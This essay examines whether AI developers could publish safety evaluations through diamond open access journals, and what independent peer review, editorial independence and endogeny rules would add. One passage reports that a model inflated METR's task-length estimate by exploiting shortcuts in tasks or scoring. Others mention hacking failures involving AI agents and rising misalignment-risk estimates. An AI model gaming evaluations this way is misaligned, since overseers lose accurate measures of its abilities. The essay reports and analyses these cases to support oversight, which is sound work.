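# Could AI developers publish their own safety evaluations as universities publish diamond open access journals, and what would independent peer review add?

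## Diamond open access, peer review and the evaluation reports of AI developers

Diamond open access is academic publishing that charges neither readers nor authors. Universities, scholarly societies, funders and volunteers provide the money and labor. Most diamond journals belong to a university or a similar institution. Like other scholarly journals, they rely on peer review, in which experts who did not write a manuscript assess it and an editor decides whether to publish it.

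AI developers also publish a good deal of technical writing for free. When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a major model, it posts a long report on its own website about what the model can do and what harm it might cause. Outsiders often have little other evidence of how dangerous the model is, and no outside editor has to approve the report. A developer could set up a free journal for these reports at little expense. Whether the journal would deserve more trust than the website depends on which scholarly publishing practices the developer adopted.

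### Who pays for a journal

Under the subscription model, libraries and individual readers pay. In *Diamond Open Access*, Kontorovich (2026) recalls being asked to pay $40 to open a paper in a mathematics journal while serving as the journal's editor-in-chief.

Many open access journals charge authors instead of readers. At the major publishers this article processing charge typically runs from $2,000 to well over $10,000, and it usually comes out of a research grant or a university budget. Anyone can then read the paper, but some researchers cannot afford to publish. The charge also gives publishers a reason to accept more papers, and Kontorovich considers editorial independence compromised once revenue depends on acceptances.

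Diamond journals drop both charges. The Association for Mathematical Research, which Kontorovich helped to found, spends about $3,000 a year on each of its journals. This covers a submission system, a website, and the permanent identifiers that let other papers cite an article reliably. Editors and reviewers work unpaid, as most academics do for commercial publishers. A journal with professional staff can cost $100,000 a year or more. Either sum would be negligible for a large AI developer. The *OA Diamond Journals Study. Part 1*, which surveyed 1,619 diamond journals in 2020 and 2021, found that the sector depends largely on volunteers, universities and government.

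People disagree about what else the word "diamond" should require. The European Diamond Capacity Hub, a support centre for these journals, lists six conditions in *What is Diamond open access?* A journal must have a registered serial number and an explicit process for evaluating papers, use open licences, and charge no fees. It must also accept submissions from authors of any affiliation, and its title must belong to a public or non-profit organisation whose mission includes research. A journal owned by a for-profit AI company would fail the ownership condition, and if it accepted papers only from the company's staff, it would also fail the authorship condition.

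Taubert (2025), in *Research on Diamond Open Access in the Long Shadow of Science Policy*, objects to making ownership part of the definition of diamond open access. Taubert attributes the condition to a practical fear that big publishing houses will exploit the label, and says it leaves researchers with free journals that fit no category. Under the minimal definition, which requires only that a journal be free to read and free to publish in, a company's in-house journal could qualify.

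The absence of fees does not show whether anyone independent has checked the work. For example, arXiv, the server where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers before or instead of journal publication, charges neither authors nor readers and organises no peer review. Kontorovich calls it "a preprint server, not a validation system." A good subscription journal charges for access but has independent reviewers assess its papers.

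Like arXiv, AI developers already publish documents that are free to read but not peer reviewed. Anthropic (2026), for example, runs a Transparency Hub with free summaries of its models and links to the full reports. Adding volume numbers and a serial number to these documents would not make them freer or better checked. It might even invite suspicion, because some journals falsely claim to conduct peer review. *Paying for Publication with Peer Review* (2026), a design for a new fee-free journal, assumes that such a journal must make its rules, its reviewers' work and its funding public rather than simply assert its rigour.

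### One manuscript through peer review

*Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), sets out what should happen after a medical journal receives a manuscript, such as a team of doctors' report on a drug trial.

The editor reads the manuscript first and may reject it without review, since journals don't have to send out every submission. If it looks promising, the editor invites reviewers, who are specialists in the subject and usually not on the journal's staff. Reviewers declare any relationship that might bias them, such as consulting work for the drug's maker, and withdraw if there is a conflict. The editor must make sure they can see all the material relevant to the evaluation. ICMJE encourages editors to have the trial's protocol and statistical plan reviewed as well, so that reviewers can compare what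 the team meant to measure with what it reported. Some journals also ask an independent biostatistician to analyse the data before they accept a trial.

The reviewers then write reports, and the authors respond. They may add an analysis, explain a method properly or withdraw a claim that the data do not support, and the revised manuscript may go back to the same reviewers. The editor then decides whether to publish, and can accept a paper over the reviewers' objections or reject one they all liked. Even after acceptance, the editor can stop publication if doubts arise about the paper's integrity.

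After a paper is published, readers can send in criticisms, and the authors have a duty to answer them and to supply data if the journal asks. When someone finds an error, the journal attaches a correction to the paper, or retracts it if the error invalidates the findings.

Peer review can provide several benefits, and a paper may get some of them without the others. Reviewers can catch errors, such as an unsuitable comparison group or a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, but they work mostly from what the authors give them and will have trouble noticing a result that was left out. A more modest benefit is better reporting. The ICMJE concedes that the value of peer review is "widely debated" but holds that it often improves how authors report their work. A third benefit is that an editor, rather than the authors, decides whether to publish, which would have some value even if the reviewers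 found nothing.

The last benefit is a public record, which consists of a fixed version of the paper with later corrections attached. This record usually omits the reviews. Under ICMJE's rules, an editor should not publish reviewers' comments unless both the reviewer and the author agree, so readers of most journals learn that a paper passed review but never see the reviewers' objections.

The editor's decision has little value if the journal's owner can overturn it. Editorial independence is the editor's power to accept, reject or correct work without the owner's approval. ICMJE's *Journal Owners and Editorial Freedom* gives editors-in-chief full authority over a journal's content and the timing of its publication. Owners should not interfere with individual articles, either directly or by creating an atmosphere in which the editor knows what the owners want.

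Owners still appoint editors and can dismiss them, but ICMJE tries to limit that power. It asks for a written contract, for dismissal only on substantial grounds such as misconduct or poor performance, and for a panel of independent experts to weigh the case instead of a few executives. The Council of Science Editors' *Relations between Editors and Publishers, Sponsoring Societies, or Journal Owners* adds that editors should choose their own editorial boards. These rules are all voluntary, and if an owner breaks them, ICMJE says editors should bring major violations to the attention of the profession and the public.

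### What AI developers test and publish

A safety evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, used to judge whether the model could cause serious harm. For the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote questions in which a laboratory procedure has gone wrong and the model has to work out why. Most people other than expert virologists lack this practical knowledge, so a model that matches the experts might help somebody make a biological weapon.

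The score depends heavily on the question format. When OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025, it reported results from a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%, so the new model looked no more capable than the old one. SecureBio recommends a harder version, which requires the model to identify every correct answer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that when SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier format may have reached a ceiling. OpenAI had disclosed which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so there is no sign of concealment. But OpenAI's report would have given readers the wrong impression, and a reviewer who knew the test might well have asked for the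 harder version.

Scoring takes judgement too. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring. When METR removed those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

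OpenAI uses "evaluation" for a single test of this kind and "assessment" for a broader judgement based on many sorts of evidence. The distinction helps readers tell apart the two main documents that developers publish.

Developers publish a system card with a new model, and most of the card is about evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, describes tests that the company ran before deployment. A risk report is closer to an assessment. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it has just released a model. The report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some that only its staff can use. It is supposed to consider test results alongside how harm could occur and the safeguards against it, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

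Anthropic's own experts draft the risk report, and its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve it. The company may redact passages from the public version for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or someone's privacy. It commits to disclosing that each redaction exists and to trying to give a brief reason for it.

### The developer's conflict of interest

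The developer chooses the tests, runs them, decides how to describe the results, and then sells the model. A reassuring result lets the launch go ahead, while an alarming one may delay it, require expensive safeguards or prevent it altogether. This conflict of interest can affect the findings even if nobody falsifies anything. The o3 example shows that a choice of question format that looks like a technical detail can change the result a lot, and a developer makes hundreds of such choices.

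Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. Readers can rarely tell from public documents whether a company has softened or withheld a bad finding. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) make the same complaint about hacking failures in July 2026 that involved AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic. They write that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them.

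Developers sometimes publish unwelcome conclusions. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 risk report. Misalignment here means that models act against their developers' intentions. The change is some evidence of the company's candour, but it isn't conclusive, because readers see only the bad news that the company chose to publish.

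There are also decent reasons for developers to do much of the testing. They have the model before anyone else and know best how it works. Brundage and colleagues accept that many of the relevant details should stay confidential, so they propose bringing in outsiders who can see the confidential material and report on it publicly.

But a developer that invites its own reviewers can still create a conflict of interest. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises several American proposals under which private organisations would certify developers' safety practices. The developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers, who would have a financial reason to be lenient. A company journal could have the same problem if the company employed the editor and the reviewers were friendly to it.

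### Six questions to ask of any venue

These six questions compare a journal, a company website and a contract with an outside evaluator on the points that affect whether a reader should believe what is published through each.

1. Who owns the venue? The owner pays the bills and can usually replace the editor, so a promise of independence is only as strong as the limits on that power.
2. Who picks the reviewers? At a journal the editor does. If the developer does it, their expertise may be beyond doubt and their willingness to offend still open to question.
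3. Who decides on publication? This includes the timing, since a critical review that appears a year after a model's launch has lost most of its use. It also includes the review itself, which a developer might be able to suppress even if it could not change a word.
4. What can reviewers see? They might have only the public text. They might instead have the unredacted report, the underlying data, the model, or the staff who ran the tests. A reviewer with the public text alone can criticise the reasoning but has to take the results on trust.
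5. What can readers see of the review? A journal may reveal only that a paper passed. Publishing the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies lets a reader judge how hard anyone looked.
6. What follows an adverse finding? A journal can demand revisions, reject a paper, correct it or retract it, and all of these act on the document. The model is a separate matter. OpenAI (2026) presented the safety findings for GPT-6 Astra in a system card that announced the model's release the same day, and under Anthropic's policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether the safety case is adequate and whether deployment goes ahead. An editor could refuse to publish a safety report and the model would still go on sale, unless the developer or a government had made the release depend on the review.

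## How university-run diamond journals control quality

A developer that wanted to start a free journal would have thousands of university journals to copy. According to three large surveys, most of these journals hide authors' names from reviewers and have written rules on research ethics. It is much harder to find out whether their reviewers catch mistakes.

### What the journals report about themselves

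The largest survey comes from *The OA Diamond Journals Study*, commissioned by cOAlition S, a group of research funders. The organisers sent 94 questions to every diamond journal they could identify in the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), a widely used index, and used mailing lists and hosting platforms to reach journals outside it. The survey ran for seven weeks in the summer of 2020, and 1,619 journals gave usable answers. Participation was voluntary, and *Charting variety, scope, and impact of open access diamond journals* (2022), an abridged version of part of the study, warns that some journals may have answered to show that they were viable and others to show that they needed support.

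No complete list of diamond journals exists, so the study estimated the total. The DOAJ listed about 10,200 of them. About 28,400 other open access journals appeared only in ROAD, a directory of open access publications with registered serial numbers. In a sample of 382 of these, about 24% stated that they did not charge authors, and about 65% either stated this or gave no information on charges. Applying those two shares to all the ROAD-only journals and adding the DOAJ journals gives a range of 17,000 to 29,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from journals that don't state whether they charge.

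The median diamond journal in the DOAJ published only 23 articles a year, and just 0.2% published 500 or more. Universities published about 72% of the diamond journals in the DOAJ. In the survey, 42% of journals named a university as their owner and 14% named a learned society. Only about half could identify a legal document that established who owned the journal, and a quarter did not know whether one existed. Unclear ownership weakens editorial independence, because editors will struggle to hold an owner to a contract if they don't know who the owner is.

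Universities own many of these journals but rarely fill them with their own staff's work. Only 5–10% of journals, depending on the region, reported that most of their authors came from the organisation that owns the journal.

The second survey, by the EU-funded project DIAMAS, covered Europe and its neighbours. DIAMAS questioned publishers and the organisations that provide services to them, so one answer could represent a single journal or dozens. *Institutional Publishing in the ERA* (2023) reports 685 valid answers from 43 countries, collected between March and May 2023, and cautions against generalising from them to all institutional publishers. The third survey, by EIFL, a non-profit organisation that works with libraries, covers 199 African journals.

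| Survey | Who answered | Double-anonymised review | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The OA Diamond Journals Study* | 1,619 journals worldwide | 67% | 78% say they follow best-practice guidelines |
| DIAMAS | 685 publishers and service providers | 76% | 63% have a policy on research integrity or publication ethics |
| EIFL | 199 African journals | 84% | 86% have policies on editorial quality and research integrity |

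These figures can't be used to rank the three groups, because the questions differed and not every respondent answered every question. A European publisher with several journals could also tick more than one kind of review.

In double-anonymised review, authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities, which makes it harder for a reviewer to favour a friend or a famous department. It would do little to prevent such bias in an AI developer's journal, because a reviewer of a report on an unreleased Claude model would know which company had written it.

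Few of the journals let readers see the reviews. Only 16 respondents to the worldwide survey used open peer review, and 7% of the European publishers that described their review methods published reviewers' reports. Three journals in EIFL's sample did so. A few free venues, such as Open Research Europe and Peer Community In, do publish reviews.

In the surveys, some owners were also closely involved in editorial work. Of the European respondents, 69% took part in the editorial management of their publications. Of those, 80% recruited and managed editorial board members and 75% found reviewers. DIAMAS warns that such involvement can endanger editors' independence, and recommends that the editorial board alone control peer review and the choice of papers. The figures probably exaggerate the problem, because many respondents answering for a "publisher" were themselves the editorial office. Still,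 a good number of journals have boards drawn largely from one institution. At nearly half of the African journals, most board members came from outside the institution, but at 19%, outsiders made up a tenth of the board or less.

### Volunteers and host institutions

About 60% of the journals in the worldwide survey rely on volunteers, and EIFL found a similar share in Africa. In *The OA Diamond Journals Study*, editors' main complaint about peer review was the difficulty of finding and keeping reviewers. Some said they could not compete with the big commercial publishers. Journals with a narrow subject, or with reviewers from a single institution, quickly ran out of people to ask, and one editor called building a community of reviewers from scratch "very difficult". A journal devoted to one company's safety evaluations would be new and narrow, and many of the people best qualified to review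 for it would work for the company or its competitors.

According to Taubert, who worked on a study of German diamond journals, editors cannot insist that a volunteer finish a task or do it in a particular way, and when resources run short, the work moves to whoever is already most committed. Eventually the journal cannot do without that person. Taubert cautions that the interview sample was small and came from one country.

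The interviews were with editors of 20 journals. One editor wanted to publish each article as soon as it was ready, but the university that provided free technical support could only handle whole issues, and the editor did not feel able to demand more. Another was nearing retirement and was the only person who understood the journal's computer system. Several attempts to find a replacement had failed. After its editor-in-chief developed a chronic illness, one journal reduced the workload by no longer taking ordinary submissions and publishing only special issues.

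Volunteers can also run a journal well. A German mathematics journal has published for free since the 1990s and now publishes more than a hundred papers a year. Two managing editors pass each manuscript to one of ten or fifteen editors-in-chief, who chooses the reviewers and manages the review. That editor can reject the paper alone but must tell the rest of the board before accepting it. Board members object perhaps one time in ten. The system spreads the work fairly but depends on colleagues trusting each other's judgement, because most papers get close attention from only one editor.

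Money fixes some of these problems. One journal with permanent support from a foundation had staff who checked submissions for plagiarism and manipulated images before sending them to reviewers. Other journals' grants ran out. One of these was about to lose all its paid staff, and its editors expected to do the proofreading themselves at weekends. An AI developer could easily avoid this by paying professional staff for as long as it liked.

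But whoever funds a journal can also stop funding it. At one natural science journal, a professor paid two technical editors from an institute's budget and noted that the money could just as well go to research. Universities mostly threaten their journals through neglect or a change of priorities, since they seldom care whether a particular paper supports or contradicts a hypothesis, whereas an AI company would care a great deal about what its journal published.

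A closer parallel is a German journal that worked with a commercial publisher. The publisher's income depended on libraries renewing their support, so it pressed the editors to deliver issues on time. The editors had to simplify and speed up their unusually careful review process, although nobody at the publisher tried to change a verdict. An AI developer with a launch date could put the same kind of pressure on reviewers without changing their reports.

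### The Diamond Open Access Standard

DIAMAS followed its survey with a standard for diamond publishing. DIAMAS's *Diamond Open Access Standard (DOAS) Guide for Journals*, which adapts the 2024 version for editors, has seven components:

- funding
- legal ownership, mission and governance
- open science
- editorial management, editorial quality and research integrity
- technical services
- visibility, communication and impact
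- equity, diversity, multilingualism and related matters

Each component contains some items that the standard requires and usually others that it merely recommends.

A journal must have a public or non-profit owner with a research mission. It must also publish a statement that explains its legal relationship with its publisher, defines the editors' rights and duties, and covers what would happen to its assets if it closed. It must set out how it selects members of its editorial bodies, how long they serve and how the board can be dissolved. An editor at a company journal would want the rules on dissolution in writing, because dissolving the board is the easiest way for an owner to remove a board it finds difficult.

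The rules on revenue are looser. A journal must have enough support from public funds or other sources to operate without fees. Funders may not influence peer review or content. Journals are only advised to state publicly where their money comes from.

Editors-in-chief or the editorial board must be fully responsible for everything the journal publishes. The standard also requires a procedure for editors and the publisher to discuss political or commercial incidents that might damage the journal's credibility, so that these do not affect editorial decisions. At least two competent people without conflicts of interest must assess each paper, through the usual form of peer review or another form of evaluation, before or after publication. A developer could therefore post a safety report on the day it released a model and have it reviewed over the following months without breaking this rule,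 although millions of people might be using the model before the review was finished.

The standard requires a journal to have a policy on research data, but only recommends encouraging authors to show their data to reviewers and publishing the reviews. A journal could meet every requirement while its reviewers saw only the manuscript. That would be fine for many humanities papers, but to review a report claiming that a model failed to help with a biological weapon, reviewers would need at least the test questions and the model's answers.

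Journals apply the standard to themselves. The guide instructs editors to compare their journal with the requirements and look for areas to improve, and it describes no outside inspection and no penalty for an overly generous self-assessment. The European Diamond Capacity Hub's *DIAMAS Landscape report on institutional publishing (2023)* also presents the tool that DIAMAS built on the standard as a way for publishers to evaluate and improve their own work. Self-assessment is a sensible way to help small journals with little money, but it gives outsiders few grounds for trusting a journal that has a motive to rate itself too highly.

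The standard also requires more than many journals had been doing. For example, it requires a public policy on digital preservation, and 57% of the journals in the 2020 survey reported having none.

### Admission to the DOAJ

The DOAJ vets journals before listing them, according to a 2024 account by Shen and Ball, who help to run the index. A journal must show that it is transparent about how it works, has an adequate peer review process, and states its copyright and licensing terms clearly. A member of the editorial team or a trained volunteer reviews the application, and a managing editor at the DOAJ makes the decision. The index accepts only 24% of applications the first time, though many journals improve their procedures and reapply. Journals can also appeal a decision they disagree with.

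The DOAJ became this strict because its earlier criteria had let in deceptive journals. By 2013 it listed about 10,000 journals, and its staff concluded that they could not filter out the deceptive ones under the existing rules. They wrote new criteria and made every journal reapply. In 2016 they removed about 3,300 that had not reapplied. Since 2021 the criteria have also capped the share of articles by a journal's own editors, board members and reviewers.

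Journals can be removed after they are admitted. A dedicated team investigates suspicious journals, looking at whether board members are competent, how peer review works and what the journal has published. The team carried out 409 investigations of journals and publishers in 2023, and many ended in exclusion for at least a year.

Most removals are for reasons other than misconduct. *The OA Diamond Journals Study* reports that the DOAJ dropped 569 journals in 2020. About 41% had stopped publishing or published fewer than the required five articles a year, and another 24% had technical problems such as dead links. A quarter had failed to follow best practice, and 39 journals, or 7%, were removed for suspected editorial misconduct.

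A DOAJ listing means that someone outside the journal has checked how it operates. This is better evidence than a self-assessment, and a developer's website has no equivalent. However, the DOAJ does not review each article again, so a listed journal can still publish a bad paper if honest reviewers miss the problem.

### How little evidence there is on results

The surveys record what editors and publishers say they do. It is easy to verify that a journal has a policy, but the journal may not follow it. *The OA Diamond Journals Study* reports that more than 9,000 journals in the DOAJ, including some that charge authors, gave their articles permanent identifiers (DOIs). Nearly all of these came from Crossref, whose terms require journals to have an archiving arrangement. Only about 6,000 journals reported having one, so roughly 3,000 seem to have accepted the rule without following it. The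 study also cites earlier research on highly ranked journals that formally declared that they followed international standards. Their policies on authorship and duplicate publication varied widely, and some had no policy.

Regional differences in the European survey are another reason to doubt that written policies show how honest journals are. DIAMAS found that 79% of respondents in Eastern Europe had a policy on research integrity or publication ethics, against 46% in Western Europe. The honesty of journals probably doesn't differ that much between the regions. Publishers more likely differ in what they write down, although the survey cannot confirm this.

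Researchers could get better evidence by measuring results, such as how many planted errors reviewers catch or how papers change between submission and publication. Very little work like this seems to exist for diamond journals as a group. Taubert reviewed 59 articles, most of them quantitative, on the number of diamond journals, their content, indexing, costs and operations, and how scholars see them. The review reports no findings on retraction rates, the quality of reporting or how well reviewers detect errors. Taubert searched databases for work in English from 2020 onwards that used the phrase "diamond open access", and added a few studies that those articles cited, so the review could have missed studies of peer review that included free journals without using the label.

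Citations are the nearest thing to an outcome that researchers have measured. Pilatti and colleagues, cited by Taubert, found that 253 of 757 open access engineering journals were diamond, and that these were overrepresented in the lower ranks by citations. Their papers might be weaker, but the rankings might also reflect the journals' language or size, or which databases count the citations. Simard and colleagues, also cited by Taubert, found only 22% of the DOAJ's diamond journals in Web of Science and 28% in Scopus, the two big commercial databases. Even a frequently cited paper may contain data that nobody has checked.

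Opinion surveys do not show how reviewing at diamond journals compares with reviewing elsewhere either. In a Swiss survey that Taubert summarises, 64% of 123 respondents thought that publishing in a diamond journal was much the same as publishing elsewhere, or only slightly different, though respondents generally rated the scientific impact of diamond journals lower. In a similarly small survey in Iran, scholars worried about the rigour of the editorial process.

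Retraction counts would be hard to interpret even if someone compiled them. Shen and Ball note that journals of all kinds retracted more than 10,000 articles in 2023, many from special issues run by guest editors. A journal with no retractions may have excellent reviewers, or it may have few readers and an editor too busy to investigate complaints.

The evidence on whether free journals last is firmer. Björk and colleagues, in a study that Taubert discusses, followed 250 journals that scientists had launched before 2002 without backing from a publisher or learned society. By 2014, 100 had stopped operating and another 23 had disappeared. This matters for safety reports because a regulator or court might want to know years later what a developer had claimed about a model.

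There is no good reason to think that volunteers review worse when the author pays no fee, and the same academics often review for both diamond and fee-charging journals. But the diamond model does not prove that a journal's reviewing works, so if a developer adopted it, readers would still need separate evidence about the developer's reviewers.

### What a developer could copy

Much of a diamond journal's formal apparatus would cost a developer little. It could publish instructions for reviewers, a policy on corrections and retractions, and a declaration of interests for everyone involved, and it could use an open licence. Crossref membership, which would give every report a permanent identifier, started at $275 a year when *The OA Diamond Journals Study* appeared, plus about a dollar for each new article. With or without a journal, the developer could also deposit each version with an independent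 archive. This may be the most useful of these inexpensive measures, because the company could not then delete or change a report without leaving evidence.

The developer could also follow the standard's recommendation to welcome negative or unexpected results. Just as a university journal would accept papers whose hypotheses failed, the developer would publish evaluations that made its model look dangerous or its safeguards look weak. This commitment would be credible only if someone outside the company knew which evaluations it had run.

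A developer partly controls whether its journal is indexed. It could supply search services with good data about each report, and commercial ownership alone does not seem to keep a journal out of the DOAJ, which already lists some from commercial publishers. The DOAJ's minimum of five articles a year might be awkward for a company that released only a few major reports. The larger obstacle is that the DOAJ would look at who edits, reviews and writes for the journal.

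An AI developer could give its journal a scholarly owner by transferring it to a university or learned society, but not just by writing a policy. The developer could still pay the journal's costs, which the DIAMAS standard allows as long as the funder has no influence over content or peer review. It would then have to submit its reports like anyone else.

A steady supply of papers from outside authors at universities, government institutes and rival developers also lets an editor reject a weak safety report and still have something to publish. If every submission comes from the journal's owner, an editor who rejects too many won't have enough papers to keep the journal going. University journals mostly avoid this problem because few depend on their own institution for most of their authors. To get the same protection, a developer would have to persuade outsiders to submit their work, and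 those outsiders might reasonably wonder why they should publish a critical study of a company's models in that company's journal.

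## Journals that publish their owners' and editors' own work

If outside authors stayed away, a developer's journal would mostly print work by the developer's own staff. Scholarly publishers have long experience with journals that publish insiders. They call one form of this endogeny, in which a journal publishes articles by its own editors, board members or reviewers. The DOAJ limits endogeny in the journals it lists, but a company's employees could write every article without breaching that limit, as long as none of them edited or reviewed for the journal.

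### How the DOAJ counts endogeny

The DOAJ allows at most 25% of the research papers in each of a journal's two latest issues to have at least one author who is an editor, board member or reviewer of the journal.

Barnes, Khamis and colleagues, who run a small diamond journal, traced earlier versions of the DOAJ's rule through the Internet Archive in their essay *In Defense of Endogeny*. The first version, from mid-2021, set the limit at 20% of the research papers in the two latest issues combined. It also counted authors who were "affiliated to the journal's institution", but the next version dropped that phrase. In April 2023 the DOAJ raised the limit to 25% and applied it to each issue separately.

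The higher limit can be harder to meet because it applies to each issue separately. Suppose a journal publishes two issues of ten papers each, and its editors wrote four papers in the first and none in the second. Its combined endogeny is 20%, which the original rule allowed. Under the present rule, the journal fails because the first issue's endogeny is 40%.

The DOAJ called the 2023 change a "clarification" and gave no reasons for it. The general worry is that an editor who submits a paper to the journal is asking close colleagues to judge it, and those colleagues may one day want the same favour. Barnes and colleagues cite a 2021 study of "self-promotion journals" by Locher and others, which found at least six infectious disease journals whose editor-in-chief was also their most prolific author. A follow-up study warned against condemning a journal on such figures alone. Some researchers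 are very productive, and editors may publish eminent authors faster because reviewers are easier to find for their papers.

### Guest editors and their special issues

The best data on endogeny come from special issues, which are collections of papers on one subject, usually overseen by a guest editor. In the forum thread *Updated DOAJ guide to applying*, a DOAJ representative quoted the rule that guest editors' own papers must be independently reviewed and make up no more than 25% of a special issue.

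Crosetto, Gómez Barreiro and Hanson (2026), in *The Issue with Special Issues*, examined 110,912 special issues published between 2015 and 2025 in 904 journals from five publishers: MDPI, Frontiers, BioMed Central (BMC), Springer Nature's Discover series and the Royal Society's two *Philosophical Transactions* journals. They matched guest editors' names against the author lists, leaving out editorials because writing those is part of a guest editor's job.

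In journals with serious endogeny, guest editors had co-written about one in seven special issue papers. Most guest editors published little or nothing in the issues they edited. Crosetto and colleagues set their threshold for misconduct at 33% of an issue's papers, which is more lenient than the DOAJ's limit. More than 1,000 special issues a year still exceeded it, including about 122 in which guest editors wrote or co-wrote more than three quarters of the papers.

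MDPI published 12,215, or 87%, of the issues above the threshold. Times Higher Education's *Guest editors use special issues to ‘publish in support of self’* (2026) gives three figures for MDPI, which seem to be separate bands because they add up to 12,215. Guest editors were authors on between a third and a half of the papers in 9,204 issues, between a half and three quarters in 1,781, and more than three quarters in 1,230. Altogether, they were authors on more than half of the papers in 3,011 MDPI issues.

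MDPI's share of the total partly reflects how many special issues it publishes. Among journals with at least one offending issue, 14% of MDPI's special issues exceeded the threshold, compared with 9% at Frontiers, 5% at the Royal Society and 24% at BMC. The BMC figure is less reliable because the researchers had to compile the data by hand. Just 100 of the 904 journals published 70% of the offending issues.

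MDPI told Times Higher Education that it limits guest editors to 25% of an issue, that an independent board member handles their papers, and that an issue with very few articles can exceed the limit by accident. The last point has some force, because about 27% of the special issues in the study contained five papers or fewer, and a single article by the guest editor makes up half of a two-paper issue. The study's totals also suggest that most issues over its one-in-three threshold exceeded it only slightly, since the 16,416 papers beyond the allowance were spread over roughly 14,000 issues, or little more than one per issue. However, Crosetto and colleagues report that MDPI, Frontiers and others remove the special issue label from papers when a collection turns out too small, which would hide some endogeny.

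Endogeny fell between 2023 and 2024, after the DOAJ threatened to delist journals whose special issues exceeded 25% endogeny. At BMC, which now has its own 25% rule, the average fell by more than seven percentage points. Crosetto and colleagues credit the DOAJ for at least part of the decline. They may be right, but this is a before-and-after comparison. Average endogeny had already peaked in 2020–21, and other things changed at about the same time as the DOAJ's threat. In 2023 Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science index, removed 82 journals over quality concerns, and a Swiss research funder stopped paying the fees for special issue articles.

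The DOAJ has influence over journals that need its listing to attract authors. It would have much less influence over OpenAI or Anthropic, because people would read their safety reports without a listing.

### When insiders are the only experts

Barnes and colleagues argue that a journal can have high endogeny for honest reasons. They founded the *Journal of Critical Study of Communication and Disability* because they thought the main journals in their discipline confined critical work on race and disability to special issues, if they published it at all. Few scholars work in this area, and many of them joined the journal's editorial team, so its first issue exceeded the DOAJ's limit. Barnes and colleagues expected to wait until their third or fourth issue for a DOAJ listing, although the journal was already eligible for Web of Science.

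They want the DOAJ to treat a high percentage as a reason to investigate. An investigator could look for suspiciously fast reviews, undisclosed conflicts of interest, or editors listed as co-authors of papers they hardly worked on. In its guidance on guest-edited collections, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, also accepts that narrow fields may need exceptions.

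AI evaluation might seem to be a field of this kind, since it is new and many of its experts work for developers. The defence holds for some reports. If a company tests a model that nobody outside the company has used, only its staff can write the first account of the results, and it would be unreasonable to reject the report for that reason.

But a journal with few outside authors can still find outside reviewers. SecureBio wrote the virology test that OpenAI used on o3, and METR has measured the abilities of several companies' models. These organisations have the skill to judge an evaluation but often lack access to the model and the data. The developer controls that access, so it can't reasonably cite a lack of informed outsiders as a reason to do without outside review.

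The disability scholars also expected their journal to depend on its founders mainly in the early years. They thought that as their field grew, other people would submit papers and the journal's endogeny would fall. A developer's journal might never change in this way. Even if universities trained thousands of evaluators, the company's employees would still write every report on its unreleased models unless the company let someone else test them.

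The insiders' incentives also differ. An academic who publishes in a friendly journal gains a publication whatever the paper concludes, while a developer gains most from a report that concludes its model is safe to sell.

### A journal with 0% endogeny

Suppose a developer starts a journal and publishes 20 evaluation reports in a year, in two issues of ten. The developer's employees write all the reports. The editor, board members and reviewers are academics from outside the company, and none of them writes for the journal.

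By the DOAJ's count, the journal's endogeny is 0%, because no author is an editor, board member or reviewer. But its owner-authored share, the share of articles written by employees of the institution that owns it, is 100%. The table compares this journal with two others. In each of those two, board members wrote six papers, three in each of the two issues.

| The journal's 20 papers | Endogeny on the DOAJ's count | Owner-authored share |
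|---|---|---|
| All by company staff, none of whom edits or reviews | 0% | 100% |
| All by company staff, one of whom sits on the board and co-wrote six | 30% | 100% |
| All by outside academics, with six by board members | 30% | 0% |

Only the first journal meets the 25% limit. The third exceeds it, although nobody who wrote for it works for the owner. The company could bring the second journal within the limit by removing one employee from the board, without changing any report.

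The first journal would have failed the 2021 version of the rule, which limited authors from the journal's own institution to 20%. Many ordinary university journals that publish their own professors and doctoral students would have failed it too. The current rule is a sensible check on academics who use a journal to promote themselves, but the conflict at a company journal is between the owner's interests and the readers'. The DOAJ could still reject a company journal for other reasons, such as inadequate peer review.

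Evidence from Turkey suggests that it is worth measuring what share of a journal's papers come from the institution that owns it. In *Academic favoritism at work*, Tutuncu, Yucedogru and Sarisoy (2022) studied 16,575 papers in 68 Turkish business and economics journals. About 30% of the papers (4,938) had at least one author from the institution that runs the journal, whether or not that author had an editorial role. Journals accepted these papers 41.5 days faster than the average paper from outside.

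Speed alone does not prove favouritism, because insiders may know better what the editors want and submit papers that need less work. However, the researchers found no such favouritism at journals listed in the Emerging Sources Citation Index, part of Web of Science, and those journals took considerably longer to accept papers. The index's requirements may have made them more careful, or they may already have been more careful when they were admitted.

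Conflict-of-interest rules would help more than the DOAJ's percentage. *Potential Editor–Author Conflicts of Interest* (Constrinus, Wu and colleagues, 2025) quotes COPE's guidance that people should not review a paper if they currently work at the same institution as any of its authors. COPE applies the same principle to editors. At a journal of a company's own staff reports, these rules would bar every employee of the company from editing or reviewing any of them.

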